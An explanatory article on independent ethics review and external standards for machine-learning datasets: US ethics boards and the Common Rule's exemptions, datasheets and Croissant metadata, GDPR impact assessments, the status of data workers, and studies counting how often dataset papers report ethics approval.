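# Independent ethics review and external standards for machine-learning datasets

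## Ethics review, external standards and assurance: what each one is

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences, voice recordings or medical records, that developers use to train or test a computer system. Many datasets contain material about people. The dataset creator is the person, research group or company that decides what goes into a dataset and then releases or uses it. Outsiders can check the creator's work in several ways. An ethics board, a committee that reviews research involving people, can review the plan before work starts. A standards body can write requirements for datasets, known as an external standard, and someone can then compare a dataset with them. An auditor can examine the finished dataset, or the creator's way of working, against stated criteria.

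Someone whose photograph is in a dataset usually can't find out how it got there. A company that downloads the dataset sees the files and the creator's description of them, but not the work that produced them. Both have to decide how far to believe the creator. In deciding, it helps to know whether anyone independently checks datasets, why such checks are rare, and what a check would have to involve before an outsider could sensibly rely on it.

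### One dataset from idea to withdrawal

A hypothetical university lab wants to improve face recognition in poor light. It plans to collect 200,000 night-time photographs of about 30,000 people from a photo-sharing site, pay online workers to label them, and release the dataset free for research. Real datasets have had many of the problems that this one could have.

A dataset that is still only an idea can't harm anyone yet, but the lab is already making choices that will matter later: which faces to look for, which labels to attach and which uses to allow. If it searches only for pictures from a few rich countries, people elsewhere will eventually face cameras whose software has learned from few faces like theirs. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) borrows a stage from software engineering called requirements analysis. It recommends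 that, before collecting anything, the team write down who will make decisions with the data and whom those decisions will affect, and ask whether a new dataset is needed at all.

When a program downloads photographs for a dataset, the people in them become data subjects, the term for anyone whose image, words, voice or records are in a dataset. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes considerable anger over face datasets built from personal photos on the site Flickr without the subjects' knowledge. The photographer may have chosen a licence that permits reuse, but the other people in the photo did not choose it, and some of them will be children.

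Labelling involves data workers, whom the lab pays, often through an online platform, to produce, label or check the contents. In this case they draw a box around each face and choose an age band and a gender. Low pay can harm them, as can seeing many disturbing pictures. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reports that about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, a huge collection of images. Paullada and colleagues add that the platforms are designed to treat these workers as interchangeable, although deciding what a picture shows requires interpretation. Labelling can also harm data subjects, since a label may be wrong or insulting.

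The lab releases the files on the condition that only researchers use them, but it loses most of its control once someone downloads them. Removing names may still leave people identifiable. When Netflix published film ratings for a competition in 2006, it replaced usernames with numbers, but two researchers identified some subscribers by matching their ratings with public ones on another website. A photograph of a face is even easier to trace because the face itself identifies the person.

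Reuse also puts at risk the people affected by systems that others train on the dataset. A traveller wrongly stopped by an airport gate may never have appeared in the lab's photographs, and the lab does not know who she is. New users can also change a dataset's purpose. The *Datasets* chapter gives the example of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face collection to which other researchers added labels for race, gender and attractiveness. The new labels made it possible to build software that classifies people by appearance in harmful ways.

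Finally, after complaints, the lab takes the dataset down. Other people still have their copies, the datasets they derived from it and the systems they trained on it. Hutchinson and colleagues say that once a creator has shared a dataset, deleting every copy is impossible. A check is therefore most useful while the lab is still planning the dataset, when a reviewer can change almost anything. After the complaints, a reviewer can do little more than close the web page that offers the dataset.

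### Ethics boards

An ethics board is best placed to review the plan. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB), and in the United Kingdom a research ethics committee (REC). These boards grew out of medical and behavioural research and its scandals. The Nuremberg Code, drafted as a set of standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, became the model for many later codes. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, American researchers observed the untreated disease in disadvantaged rural black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to identify the principles that research on people should follow. The commission set them out in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes.

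The commission chose three principles and attached a practical requirement to each. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice it requires informed consent, which must be voluntary and based on information the person has understood. Research codes generally also require that subjects be told they can withdraw at any time. Our lab would have difficulty with that last requirement, since it cannot remove anyone's data from copies it no longer controls.

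Beneficence means avoiding harm and getting the best balance of benefit over risk, so someone has to assess the benefits and risks. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it, and it governs the choice of subjects. The commission warned against picking groups of people, such as welfare patients and prisoners, "simply because of their easy availability". A lab that uses one website's photographs because they are easy to download arguably chooses its subjects in a similar way.

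US federal regulations require a board to have at least five members. At least one must be a scientist, one a non-scientist, and one a person with no other tie to the institution (a single member can fill more than one of these roles). A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can approve a project, demand changes, or refuse it, and it can later suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. University officials may reject a project the board has approved but cannot approve one it has refused. A board could therefore tell our lab to ask people's permission, drop the pictures of children, or give the files only to researchers who sign an agreement.

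All of this depends on the project reaching the board. The commission's rule of thumb was that any activity with an element of research should undergo review for the protection of human subjects. The regulations, however, apply only to work that meets the legal definition of human-subjects research, and many datasets fall outside it.

### Datasheets and Croissant files

A lab can describe what it did whether or not an ethics board has reviewed its plan, and two formats for this are now common.

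A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about why and how they made it and how others should use it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, with questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. In the collection section, creators state how much crowdworkers earned, whether there was an ethics review and what its outcome was, and whether data subjects consented and can withdraw their consent. An early draft had a separate section on law and ethics. Company product teams tended to skip it, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions into the other sections and, on lawyers' advice, removed those explicitly about compliance with regulations.

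Croissant is a format that software can read. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, maintains it, and the current version is MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). A Croissant file has four parts:

- general information, including the creator, the licence and the publication date;
- a list of the data files;
- the structure of the records in them;
- details that matter for machine learning, such as which records are for training and which for testing.

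It can also hold provenance, the record of where data came from and what people or programs did to it. An optional extension covers responsible AI. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* that they built it because earlier formats relied on prose with no standard structure, which machines process badly. The first version, MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), has twenty fields for matters such as collection methods, annotator demographics, sensitive information, known biases and limits. Nineteen take text and one takes dates. None is specifically for ethics review or consent, although a creator could mention either in the free text.

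Both formats contain the creator's own statements. Gebru and colleagues took their analogy from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet and international standards also specify how manufacturers should test components. Datasheets for datasets are not backed by such tests, and Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend them as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

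NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has made the responsible-AI fields in Croissant files compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. The guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* is more specific than the field names. It tells authors to confirm whether an ethics review took place if they have medical data, and to describe compensation if they used crowdworkers. The NeurIPS validator then automatically checks that the file is valid JSON (a common text format for data), that it follows the Croissant schema, that the required fields are present, and that the records load in a reasonable time. It does not check whether the entries are true, so a false statement about consent would pass if it were in the right field.

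Outsiders can directly check one optional part of a Croissant file, the checksum, which is a short code computed from a data file's contents. Anyone who downloads the data file can recompute the code. A match shows that the data file is the one the creator described, but it is not evidence of how the photographs in it were obtained.

### Disclosure, review, conformity and assurance

Papers about datasets often confuse four different things, any of which a dataset's creator might have without the others. An ethical disclosure is any statement by the creator about ethics, possible harm or wider effects, and a datasheet is a long one. Ethics review is a board's judgement of a research plan. Conformity means that a dataset, or some part of the work on it, meets a standard's requirements. Assurance is an evidence-based conclusion, from someone independent of the creator, that lets other people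 rely on the creator's claim.

| | What the lab might write | Whose judgement it is | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "Some photographs may show children." | The lab's | Whether the statement is true and complete |
| Ethics review | "Our university's board approved the plan." | The board's | Whether the lab kept to the plan |
| Conformity | "Our metadata file conforms to Croissant 1.1." | That of whoever compared the file with the standard, possibly the lab | Whether the standard has any bearing on the harm in question |
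| Assurance | "An outside auditor checked our consent records against the photographs and found them complete." | The auditor's | Anything the auditor did not examine |

The second row is the easiest to misread. A board's approval is a decision by people outside the lab, but the lab's report of that approval is a disclosure. Unless the lab publishes the board's letter, the reader has only the lab's word that a review took place and covered this dataset. Even the letter would mainly concern a plan that the lab had described to the board.

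Conformity can be just as weak. The Croissant specification requires each file to include a line, written by the file's creator, declaring that it conforms. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It is stronger because the creator doesn't make the judgement, but how much stronger depends on what the standard requires and what the certifier examined.

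Hutchinson and colleagues adopt an account of accountability in which someone provides information, a forum of others discusses it and can ask for more, and the forum then imposes consequences. Documentation supplies the first of these three phases, and they call it necessary but not sufficient. The engineering habits they recommend for datasets include independent checks during and after development, and treating a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent".

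### Degrees of independence

Independence comes in degrees. At the lowest level, the lab checks its own work, as when a doctoral student goes back through the photographs to look for children. This can catch plenty of mistakes, but the student's supervisor wants the dataset released. At the next level, a colleague from another department or a customer who plans to use the files does the checking. At the highest level, the checker is a body with no stake in the lab or the dataset. Standards writers call these first-party, second-party and third-party checks, though on a strict reading the colleague's check is still first-party because the colleague and the student work for the same university.

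A customer that wants to train a product on a dataset has a strong reason to check whether the labels are accurate, but much less reason to ask whether the people in the photographs agreed to be included, unless it fears a lawsuit. Its check could therefore be independent of the lab and still not help the data subjects.

University ethics boards are moderately independent. Their members do not belong to the lab, and at least one comes from outside the institution, but most usually work for the university that employs the researchers and shares credit for their publications. Whatever its name, a committee of a company's own staff that reviews the company's datasets is less independent.

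## What ethics rules cover, and why most datasets fall outside them

The main US regulation on ethics boards is called the Common Rule because many federal departments have adopted the same text. It requires review only for projects that meet several conditions, and a dataset that fails any one of them needs no review. The conditions are in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives their wording after the last major revision.

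### The Common Rule, condition by condition

The project has to be research, meaning a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A university lab that builds a dataset so that others can train and compare face recognition systems plainly meets this. A company collecting data only to train or test its own algorithm might argue that it isn't after general knowledge. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) accepts that argument only for an algorithm that will never run on anything except the original data. If the developer means to use the tool on other people, the work resembles the development of a diagnostic test and should have the same oversight. (SACHRP is a committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research. SACHRP's documents are advisory and do not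 represent official policy.)

A website that gathers photographs to run its service isn't doing research, and neither is a hospital that keeps records to treat patients, although later use of the material can be research. The regulation also excludes journalism, public-health surveillance and some police and national security work.

The research must also involve a human subject, which the regulation defines as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information in one of two ways. The investigator may intervene or interact with the person, including through any communication, and then use, study or analyse the resulting information. The investigator may also obtain, use, study, analyse or generate "identifiable private information", even without meeting the person. Because the definition covers only living people, a collection of Victorian portraits has no human subjects.

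Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording, or if someone gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. A photograph on an open web page usually meets neither condition. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose it is, so a brain scan without a name usually isn't identifiable.

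That second judgement can easily turn out to be wrong, as the Netflix ratings showed. The regulation requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means within a year and then at least every four years. In 2022 SACHRP said the re-examination was overdue.

Some human-subjects research is exempt. Four of the exemptions matter most for datasets:

- surveys, interviews, tests and observation of public behaviour, including video recording;
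- brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance;
- secondary research, meaning the reuse of information that someone first collected for another purpose;
- secondary research for which people earlier gave broad consent.

The first two also require either that the records not readily identify anyone, that disclosure not threaten people's legal position, finances, job prospects, education or reputation, or that a board carry out a limited review of the privacy arrangements. Broad consent also requires a limited review.

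Most datasets come from secondary research, which has looser conditions for exemption. It is exempt if the information is publicly available, even when it identifies people. It is also exempt if the researchers record the information without identifying the subjects, do not contact them and do not try to re-identify them. Another provision exempts certain uses of health records that US medical privacy law already regulates. The exemption for secondary research also covers information about children, unlike the one for harmless interventions, which is limited to adults.

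The regulation doesn't define "publicly available". AlgorithmWatch's undated article *The ethical abyss of big data research* reports that the researcher Kalev Leetaru asked universities, funders and scientists how they judged such data. One respondent said that any dataset anyone can download counts as public, even if it came from a security breach. That is one opinion, but the exemption's wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

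Sources also disagree about who decides that a study is exempt. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) write in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that a board must certify the exemption. But according to HHS guidance, the regulations do not require anyone other than the investigator to make the decision, although HHS has long advised institutions against leaving it to investigators because they have a conflict of interest. The guidance cites section numbers from before 2018, but the revised regulations require a board only for exemptions that need a limited review. A university may let a researcher fill in an online checklist and start work immediately.

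Finally, the rule applies only to research that a participating federal department conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. HHS notes that many institutions choose to apply it to all their research on people, whoever pays. They could once commit to this formally by ticking a box in their agreement with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that enforces the rule, but the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics, reports that OHRP is removing the box. A university can keep the same policy, but as NCURA Magazine (2024) explains, OHRP will not oversee the additional research it covers. States can impose their own duties, and Ropes & Gray's *Revisions to Common Rule Delayed Until January 21 2019* (2018) names New York as one that does. The federal rule mostly does not apply to a company spending its own money, though the Food and Drug Administration has separate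 requirements for testing products such as drugs and medical devices.

### Four ways to obtain 10,000 faces

Suppose four teams each want 10,000 images of faces to train a recognition system. Three work at US universities and one at a company.

| Source of the images | Human subject? | Exempt? | Does the rule bind the team? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers whom the team photographs | Yes, through interaction | Possibly, if all are adults | Yes, with federal money or under university policy | Some review, perhaps brief |
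| A public website that the team scrapes | Usually not, because the images aren't private | Yes, if the images do count as private | As above | No review |
| A released dataset that paid workers relabel | People pictured: usually not. Workers: disputed | People pictured: yes, if the dataset is public | As above | Usually no review |
| Photographs from the users of the company's app | Yes, if the work is research and the photographs are private | Probably not | No, without federal support | No review required |

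The volunteers get the most protection. Because the team has to meet them, each is a human subject, and a board can insist that they understand what will happen to their pictures. The review may still be light. The team might claim the exemption for harmless interventions by arguing that disclosing an ordinary portrait couldn't harm anyone. If that fails and the risk is minimal, the board can have one experienced member review the application under an expedited procedure. That member can approve the project, but only the full board can reject it.

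The scraped images fall outside review because collecting them does not count as research on human subjects. Even if a board considered a wedding picture private because the guest never expected the photographer to publish it, the public-data exemption would still exclude the project from review. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) examined 125 computer-vision datasets built from public sources. They report that US boards typically do not require review of research on public data, and they cite interviews with photographers who were unhappy to find their Flickr pictures in an IBM face dataset. The rule perversely subjects a team that asks people for their pictures to more scrutiny than one that takes them without asking.

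In the relabelling case, suppose a team takes faces that someone else has already collected and pays workers to mark each one as trustworthy or untrustworthy. The labels could do the people pictured a good deal of harm, but the team has not contacted them and the files are already public. If the dataset's creators gave it only to approved applicants, the team would find it harder to call the images public, and faces are unlikely to meet the alternative condition that nobody can readily tell who the subjects are.

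The app users arguably have the best claim to a review. They uploaded their pictures to edit them or share them with friends, and the company knows their names, so their photographs fit the definition of identifiable private information better than anything on a public website. But the rule doesn't bind the company's team. If the company passed the photographs and names to a federally funded university lab, the lab would probably have to submit the project to its ethics board.

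SACHRP reached a similar view of AI research in general. Studies would need review only if their data isn't public, the investigator can readily identify the subjects, and no other privacy regime protects the data. A board would probably rate even these studies as minimal risk, use the expedited procedure and waive consent. The committee concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

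### What a board may count as a risk

When a dataset does reach a board, section 46.111 of the regulation limits what the board may weigh. The board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the research may produce. But it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks within its responsibility. The regulation's example is effects on public policy, which suggests the rule is meant to keep boards from blocking research because they dislike its possible consequences.

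For a face dataset, the board can ask whether a volunteer's portrait might leak or help a stranger find out where she works. It has little basis for asking whether police will later use software trained on the portraits to follow demonstrators. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* describes a similar problem in medicine, where an AI system might use clinical research data to recommend racially biased diagnoses or insurance decisions. Some would say this lies outside a board's authority.

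A careful board could read the wording as allowing it to treat a foreseeable harm to the people in the dataset as a risk of the research itself, however late the harm arrives. But SACHRP expected most boards to read the sentence as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. The committee also noticed that a board may count benefits to society in favour of a project, but not comparable harms to society against it. This makes approval more likely for a dataset whose main benefits and harms both come from later use.

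### Data workers: information "from" them or "about" them

Data workers, unlike people in scraped photographs, deal directly with researchers. According to Kaushik and colleagues, whether this makes them human subjects depends on whether the information that researchers analyse is about the workers or merely comes from them.

Some studies are clearly about the workers who write the data, which makes those workers human subjects in the ordinary sense. In one experiment, researchers paid one group of workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage of text, and paid a second group another 15 cents whenever a question fooled an existing AI model. They then compared what the two groups wrote. In another study, each worker wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies and gave details such as age and gender, so that the researchers could study how deception varied between groups.

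Labelling is different because a worker who marks the verbs in a sentence provides information about the sentence. Kaushik and colleagues support this reading by pointing out that some research teams pay workers to highlight the words that justify a label, while others do the highlighting themselves. The task is the same, so it should be classified the same way, and nobody thinks that researchers who label their own data are experimenting on themselves. On this argument, the hired workers are extra research staff. Kaushik and colleagues add that if everyone who supplied information to a project were a subject, the members of every biomedical research team would be subjects too, which they consider absurd.

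Universities disagree about what counts as human-subjects research. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things such as cafeteria menus may not count. Loyola University's guidance covers any interaction with participants that produces data for publication. A labelling project could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

The "about" test also lacks clear official backing. SACHRP considered whether scraped face images are "about" the people in them when a researcher wants only to characterise faces in general. It decided that the regulation was never meant to require that question, and that asking it would needlessly complicate decisions about exemptions. The committee was discussing people whose data is in a dataset, not the workers who label it. If boards applied its view to workers too, many more labellers would count as subjects, but the symmetry argument seems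 a good reason not to go that far.

The distinction does create a loophole, which works like this:

1. A team pays workers to write text, trains a model on it and releases the dataset with an anonymous code for each worker. It has analysed only information from the workers, so it may need no review.
2. A second team downloads the dataset and studies the workers. It never meets them and has no names, so it may need no review either.

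If one team had done both parts, a board would have had to review the project, including how the team treated the workers. Real projects have been divided this way. Several groups released language datasets with anonymous worker codes, and Geva and colleagues later used such datasets to test whether models trained on some workers' writing failed on other people's, and to train models to predict which worker had written a given text. A single team can get the same result without releasing anything, by anonymising its own data between two separate applications.

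Most, but not all, of this work is harmless. In one project, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers built a scheme for classifying the offensive language people used. Someone could use such data to identify the workers most inclined to be offensive, or best at it.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition of a human subject, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" information obtained through interaction. The team that collected the data would then need approval before releasing data that others could use to study its workers. But the definition would still include the words "about whom", so a team could still argue that its labels came from its workers but were not about them. The proposal therefore depends on a second request, that OHRP explain what "about" means.

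Releasing the data is not part of the single-team version, so the new word would not affect it. To address this, the three suggest that boards consider related studies together. They admit that this is difficult in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions after collecting the data.

They do not want boards to treat every data worker as a research subject, and would rely on employment law and workplace safety rules for ordinary labelling. Amazon, which runs the labour platform Mechanical Turk, was among their funders. An ethics board is an odd body to set wages, but many online workers are contractors doing piecework for clients in other countries, and employment law often gives them little protection. Taking them out of the ethics system may leave nobody checking how they are treated.

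### Britain, the EU and impact assessments

Britain has no single equivalent of the Common Rule. The law requires a research ethics committee to review certain health research, including trials of medicines and some studies of adults who cannot consent for themselves. For most other research, universities and funders set the requirement. A British university lab that scrapes images of faces may have to apply to its university's committee if the university's policy covers people's online data, but a company that does the same usually has no committee to apply to. In the EU, the Clinical Trials Regulation makes ethics review compulsory for drug trials, while national laws and institutions determine whether most other research needs review. Projects applying for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, also go through an ethics check that covers personal data and AI.

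Data protection law makes a bigger difference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, which Britain kept in largely the same form after leaving the EU, applies to both companies and universities, whoever funds the work. It protects information about any identifiable living person, and a face on a public website is still personal data. The GDPR relaxes some rules for researchers. With suitable safeguards, they may reuse data collected for another purpose, and they need not notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort.

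Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation must describe what it plans to do, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out how it will reduce them. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 list nine criteria for high risk, including large scale, new technology and vulnerable people such as children. Meeting two of them is usually enough to require an assessment. A team that scraped 10,000 faces for a recognition system, or a company that used its customers' photographs for one, would very probably need an assessment, though neither would need approval from an ethics board in the United States.

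An impact assessment is not equivalent to ethics review, because the organisation that wants the data writes the assessment and decides whether to go ahead. The organisation must take advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of data subjects "where appropriate". It must consult the regulator, which can forbid the plan, only if it finds that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The GDPR doesn't require the organisation to publish the assessment, so the people in the photographs may never see it. The assessment also doesn't cover whether data workers earn a fair wage.

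In other respects the assessment goes further than a US board's review. It has no exemption for public data, and the organisation may consider discrimination and other harms to people outside the dataset. Regulators can demand to see the assessment and can fine an organisation that failed to do one. But each organisation assesses its own handling of the data, so the assessment is not independent, and a creator's assessment may reveal little about what later users will do.

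### Should large datasets need a board by law?

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, call for mandatory ethics boards for the creation of large datasets. They list six image collections, the largest with more than 300 million pictures, and report that none of the images in any of them were obtained with consent. The creators of Tiny Images, one of the six, had reported that 23% of its 79 million images contained people.

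ImageNet includes voyeuristic beach photographs and other pictures taken without consent. Most worryingly, Prabhu and Birhane found that commercial face-search engines could easily identify the people in them, who were mostly women and included teachers, doctors and professors. The researchers withheld further details to avoid drawing attention to the pictures. They also argue that a Creative Commons licence, which dataset creators often cite as permission, covers only copyright.

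This is a strong case against exempting data merely because it is public. But the proposal doesn't specify how large a dataset must be, who would appoint the boards or what they could forbid. The remedies that Prabhu and Birhane work out in more detail are technical and editorial, such as removing images, blurring faces, using synthetic pictures and publishing audit cards.

Exposure, blackmail and loss of privacy all fall on the people pictured, so a board could weigh those harms under the present rule if the dataset reached it. Boards judge the risk to participants and not to society, so covering harms to everyone else would require either changing the rule's sentence on long-range effects or adding a separate review, as Stanford has done for some research. SACHRP suggested that HHS itself weigh harms to groups when it decides which AI projects to fund.

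A more serious problem is that compulsory review could easily become a formality. If boards kept their present criteria and behaved as SACHRP expected, one member would rate a scraped dataset as minimal risk, waive consent and approve it. The face-search evidence gives boards a reason to doubt that rating, but nothing would require them to act on it. A useful mandate would need to set standards for the decision, such as when a creator must blur faces, exclude children or restrict access.

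Critics could also say that board members don't know enough about machine learning. This gap is real, but it looks fixable. The regulation lets a board invite outside experts, who cannot vote, and boards can appoint members with the right background. Fifteen institutions saw a gap in what boards had and have joined with PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, to write guidance and checklists on AI and large datasets. Board members can also ask, without understanding how a neural network learns, where the photographs came from and whether a stranger could name the people in them.

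The practical burden of consent is harder to deal with, because nobody can ask everyone in 79 million photographs for permission. Prabhu and Birhane consider replacing such photographs with pictures of people who consent and are paid, but they worry that only rich organisations could then afford datasets and that most of the people in them would be poor. A board could accept other protections in place of consent, but that would weaken the principle behind the proposal.

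The hardest objection to answer is that boards have no authority over many companies. Google owns the 300-million-image collection, JFT-300M, and has never released it, so a stricter rule for federally funded universities would not cover it. Companies can set up their own boards, but then they choose the members and can ignore the advice. Congress could instead tie the review requirement to the dataset, whoever pays for it, much as the GDPR ties impact assessments to the handling of personal data.

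## How many dataset papers report an ethics review

Few dataset papers mention an ethics board, as expected, since most datasets fall outside the rules for ethics board review. In the most direct count, which stops at 2020, creators mentioned a board for 5 of 100 computer-vision datasets that contained people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often creators of new machine-learning datasets report a board's review, so the available figures describe past practice.

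The nearest recent figure comes from IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) covers 255 IEEE VIS papers from 2024 and 2025, of which 189 described work with human participants. Twenty-six of the 189 (14%) reported both ethics approval and informed consent, and only 6 (3%) also gave an approval number. More than 14% may have reported ethics approval, because the 26 exclude papers that mentioned approval but not consent. The 63% in the title seems to be the other 163 papers as a share of all 255, but they make up 86% of the 189 papers with human participants.

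The research team says that a missing statement doesn't mean the work lacked approval. Most of these papers are probably not about datasets, so the 14% can't be used to estimate how many dataset papers report an ethics review. It does show that some computing researchers who work directly with people still often don't mention ethics review.

### Five in a hundred vision datasets

Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna studied how the creators of computer-vision datasets describe their work in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021). They started with 50,694 papers from computer-vision proceedings, read a few randomly chosen papers for each of many tasks, and listed the datasets those papers used or cited. Adding related datasets and an existing list of face collections brought the total to 487 datasets. They took the 13 with more than 4,000 citations, then chose another 100 in the same proportions of face,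 body and other datasets as the full list. The sample runs from 1994 to 2020, with an average year of 2011.

For each dataset, they read the paper, the website and any extra material such as slides, and recorded 95 features. A hundred of the datasets contained people. The creators of five of these mentioned a US ethics board or a foreign equivalent: the Forensic Facial Examiner Study, HumanEva, MORPH, ND-TWINS-2009-2010 and CAFE, a set of children's facial expressions. The creators of five others mentioned privacy in some way, and none mentioned both.

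The 95 datasets without a review board include nude images gathered from the web to train a nudity detector, and photographs of people before and after plastic surgery. The surgery dataset's creators wrote that privacy issues made such pictures extremely difficult to collect and then, according to Scheuerman and colleagues, scraped them from the web.

"Human subjects" in this study means people who appear in the data, a much broader group than the legal category. Only 72 of the sampled datasets were for face or body tasks, so at least 28 of the hundred must have been for tasks such as object recognition, with images that included people. Many of the 95 whose creators mentioned no review board would not have needed review under US rules. The 5% therefore measures how often creators mentioned a board, not how often they broke a rule.

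Five is also a small number to build on. If the hundred datasets were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 11%, meaning that a true rate anywhere in that range could fairly easily produce a count of five. (The textbook shortcut adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, here 4.3 percentage points, and gives roughly 1% to 9%. It works badly for rates near zero. Wilson's method, which copes better with them, gives 2.2% to 11.2%.)

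The sample was not a simple random one because the researchers deliberately included the 13 most cited datasets, but this probably matters little. Even if all 13 contained people and none mentioned a board, leaving them out would raise the rate only to 5 in 87, or just under 6%. The source of the list matters more. It came from published vision research, so it would miss text collections and datasets that companies kept private. One researcher did most of the coding, with spot checks by the other two, and two overlooked mentions would have turned 5% into 7%. The interval doesn't account for any of these limitations or for changes since 2020.

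### A regulatory score with approval somewhere inside it

In *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) scored 60 datasets separately on fairness, privacy and regulatory compliance. The datasets, 52 of faces and 8 of chest X-rays, were released between 2006 and 2021. For regulatory compliance, a dataset could earn one point each for approval by an institution such as an ethics board, consent from the people in the data, and a way for those people to have their data removed or corrected. The coders checked each dataset's paper, web page and GitHub page, and gave a point only if one of these explicitly stated that the criterion was met.

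The mean was 0.58 out of 3. In the published tables, 31 datasets score 0, 24 score 1, four score 2 and one scores 3. The tables give only these totals, so a reader can't simply look up how many datasets had approval, but it is possible to set limits:

- The 31 datasets with no points had no approval that the coders could find, which leaves at most 29 with approval.
- Two datasets with a single point, UTKFace and IJB-C, offer removal, according to Mittal and colleagues. That must be where their point came from, so the maximum falls to 27, or 45%.
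- Only the dataset with full marks must have had approval, since the four with two points could have earned them for consent and removal. The minimum is therefore 1, or 2%.

Comparing the results with those of Scheuerman and colleagues narrows the range slightly. MORPH and CAFE are in both studies and are among the five that mention a board. CMU Multi-PIE and Texas 3D, which have one point each, also seem to be in both but are not among the five. If the two teams read the documents the same way, between 3 and 25 of the 60 datasets had approval, or 5% to 42%. That range is too wide to confirm or contradict the 5-in-100 figure.

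The total is also a poor guide to review because a scraped collection with a removal form can get the same score as a dataset whose plan a board examined. A score of 0 does not mean that the creators broke the law. Mittal and colleagues accept that a lack of consent may not breach any rule, and they use it "for lack of a more subtle evaluation". They also left out datasets that the creators had withdrawn. Some of the best-known withdrawals followed privacy complaints, so the remaining datasets may look better than the field did.

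Three of the seven authors worked at Meta, and one of them, Cristian Canton Ferrer, helped create Meta's Casual Conversations. That dataset is the only one with full regulatory marks, and it has the highest average across the three scores. However, the paper states that staff and students at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur carried out the experiments. It also gives no regulatory points to YouTube Faces and Adience, two older datasets that another of the Meta authors, Tal Hassner, helped create. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the marks against the public documents, but not to discard them.

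### Language research, by activity, country and employer

Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, studied ethics review in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They searched a large archive of conference, journal and workshop papers for six phrases: "review board", "ethics board", "ethics panel", "ethics committee", "consent form" and "IRB". Fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006 had sought a board's approval, and fewer than 1.3% since 2016.

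The search up to 2019 found 210 papers. After reading them, the researchers judged that about 94% had obtained approval and that most of the others only recommended ethics review to their readers. The 94% figure looks too high, because 29 of the 210 papers (14%) mentioned a consent form but no review board.

They looked more closely at 58 papers from outside the workshops to see what the approval was for. Some papers had approval for more than one activity.

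| Activity that the approval covered | Papers (of 58) |
|---|---|
| Collecting new data | 24 |
| Annotating data | 20 |
| User studies, such as surveys and interviews | 12 |
| Scraping web pages or social media | 7 |
| Reusing and further annotating existing data | 1 |
| A whole system | 1 |

This is largely what one would expect under the US rules. Researchers went to a board when they dealt with people directly, but seldom when they used existing text. The subject mattered too. Nearly half of the papers that mentioned a board dealt with sensitive topics such as mental health or hate speech, and another fifth involved recording people's eye movements, brain activity, voices or faces.

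Santy and colleagues also broke down the mentions in main conference papers from 2012 to 2020 by country and employer. The United States had 47 mentions in 5,368 papers (0.9%), the United Kingdom 5 in 1,088 (0.5%) and China 2 in 2,350 (0.1%). Sweden had the highest rate (2%), but this is based on only two of 100 papers. Some of the difference between countries may come from the search phrases, which are in English and use the names that review boards have in the countries most represented at these conferences.

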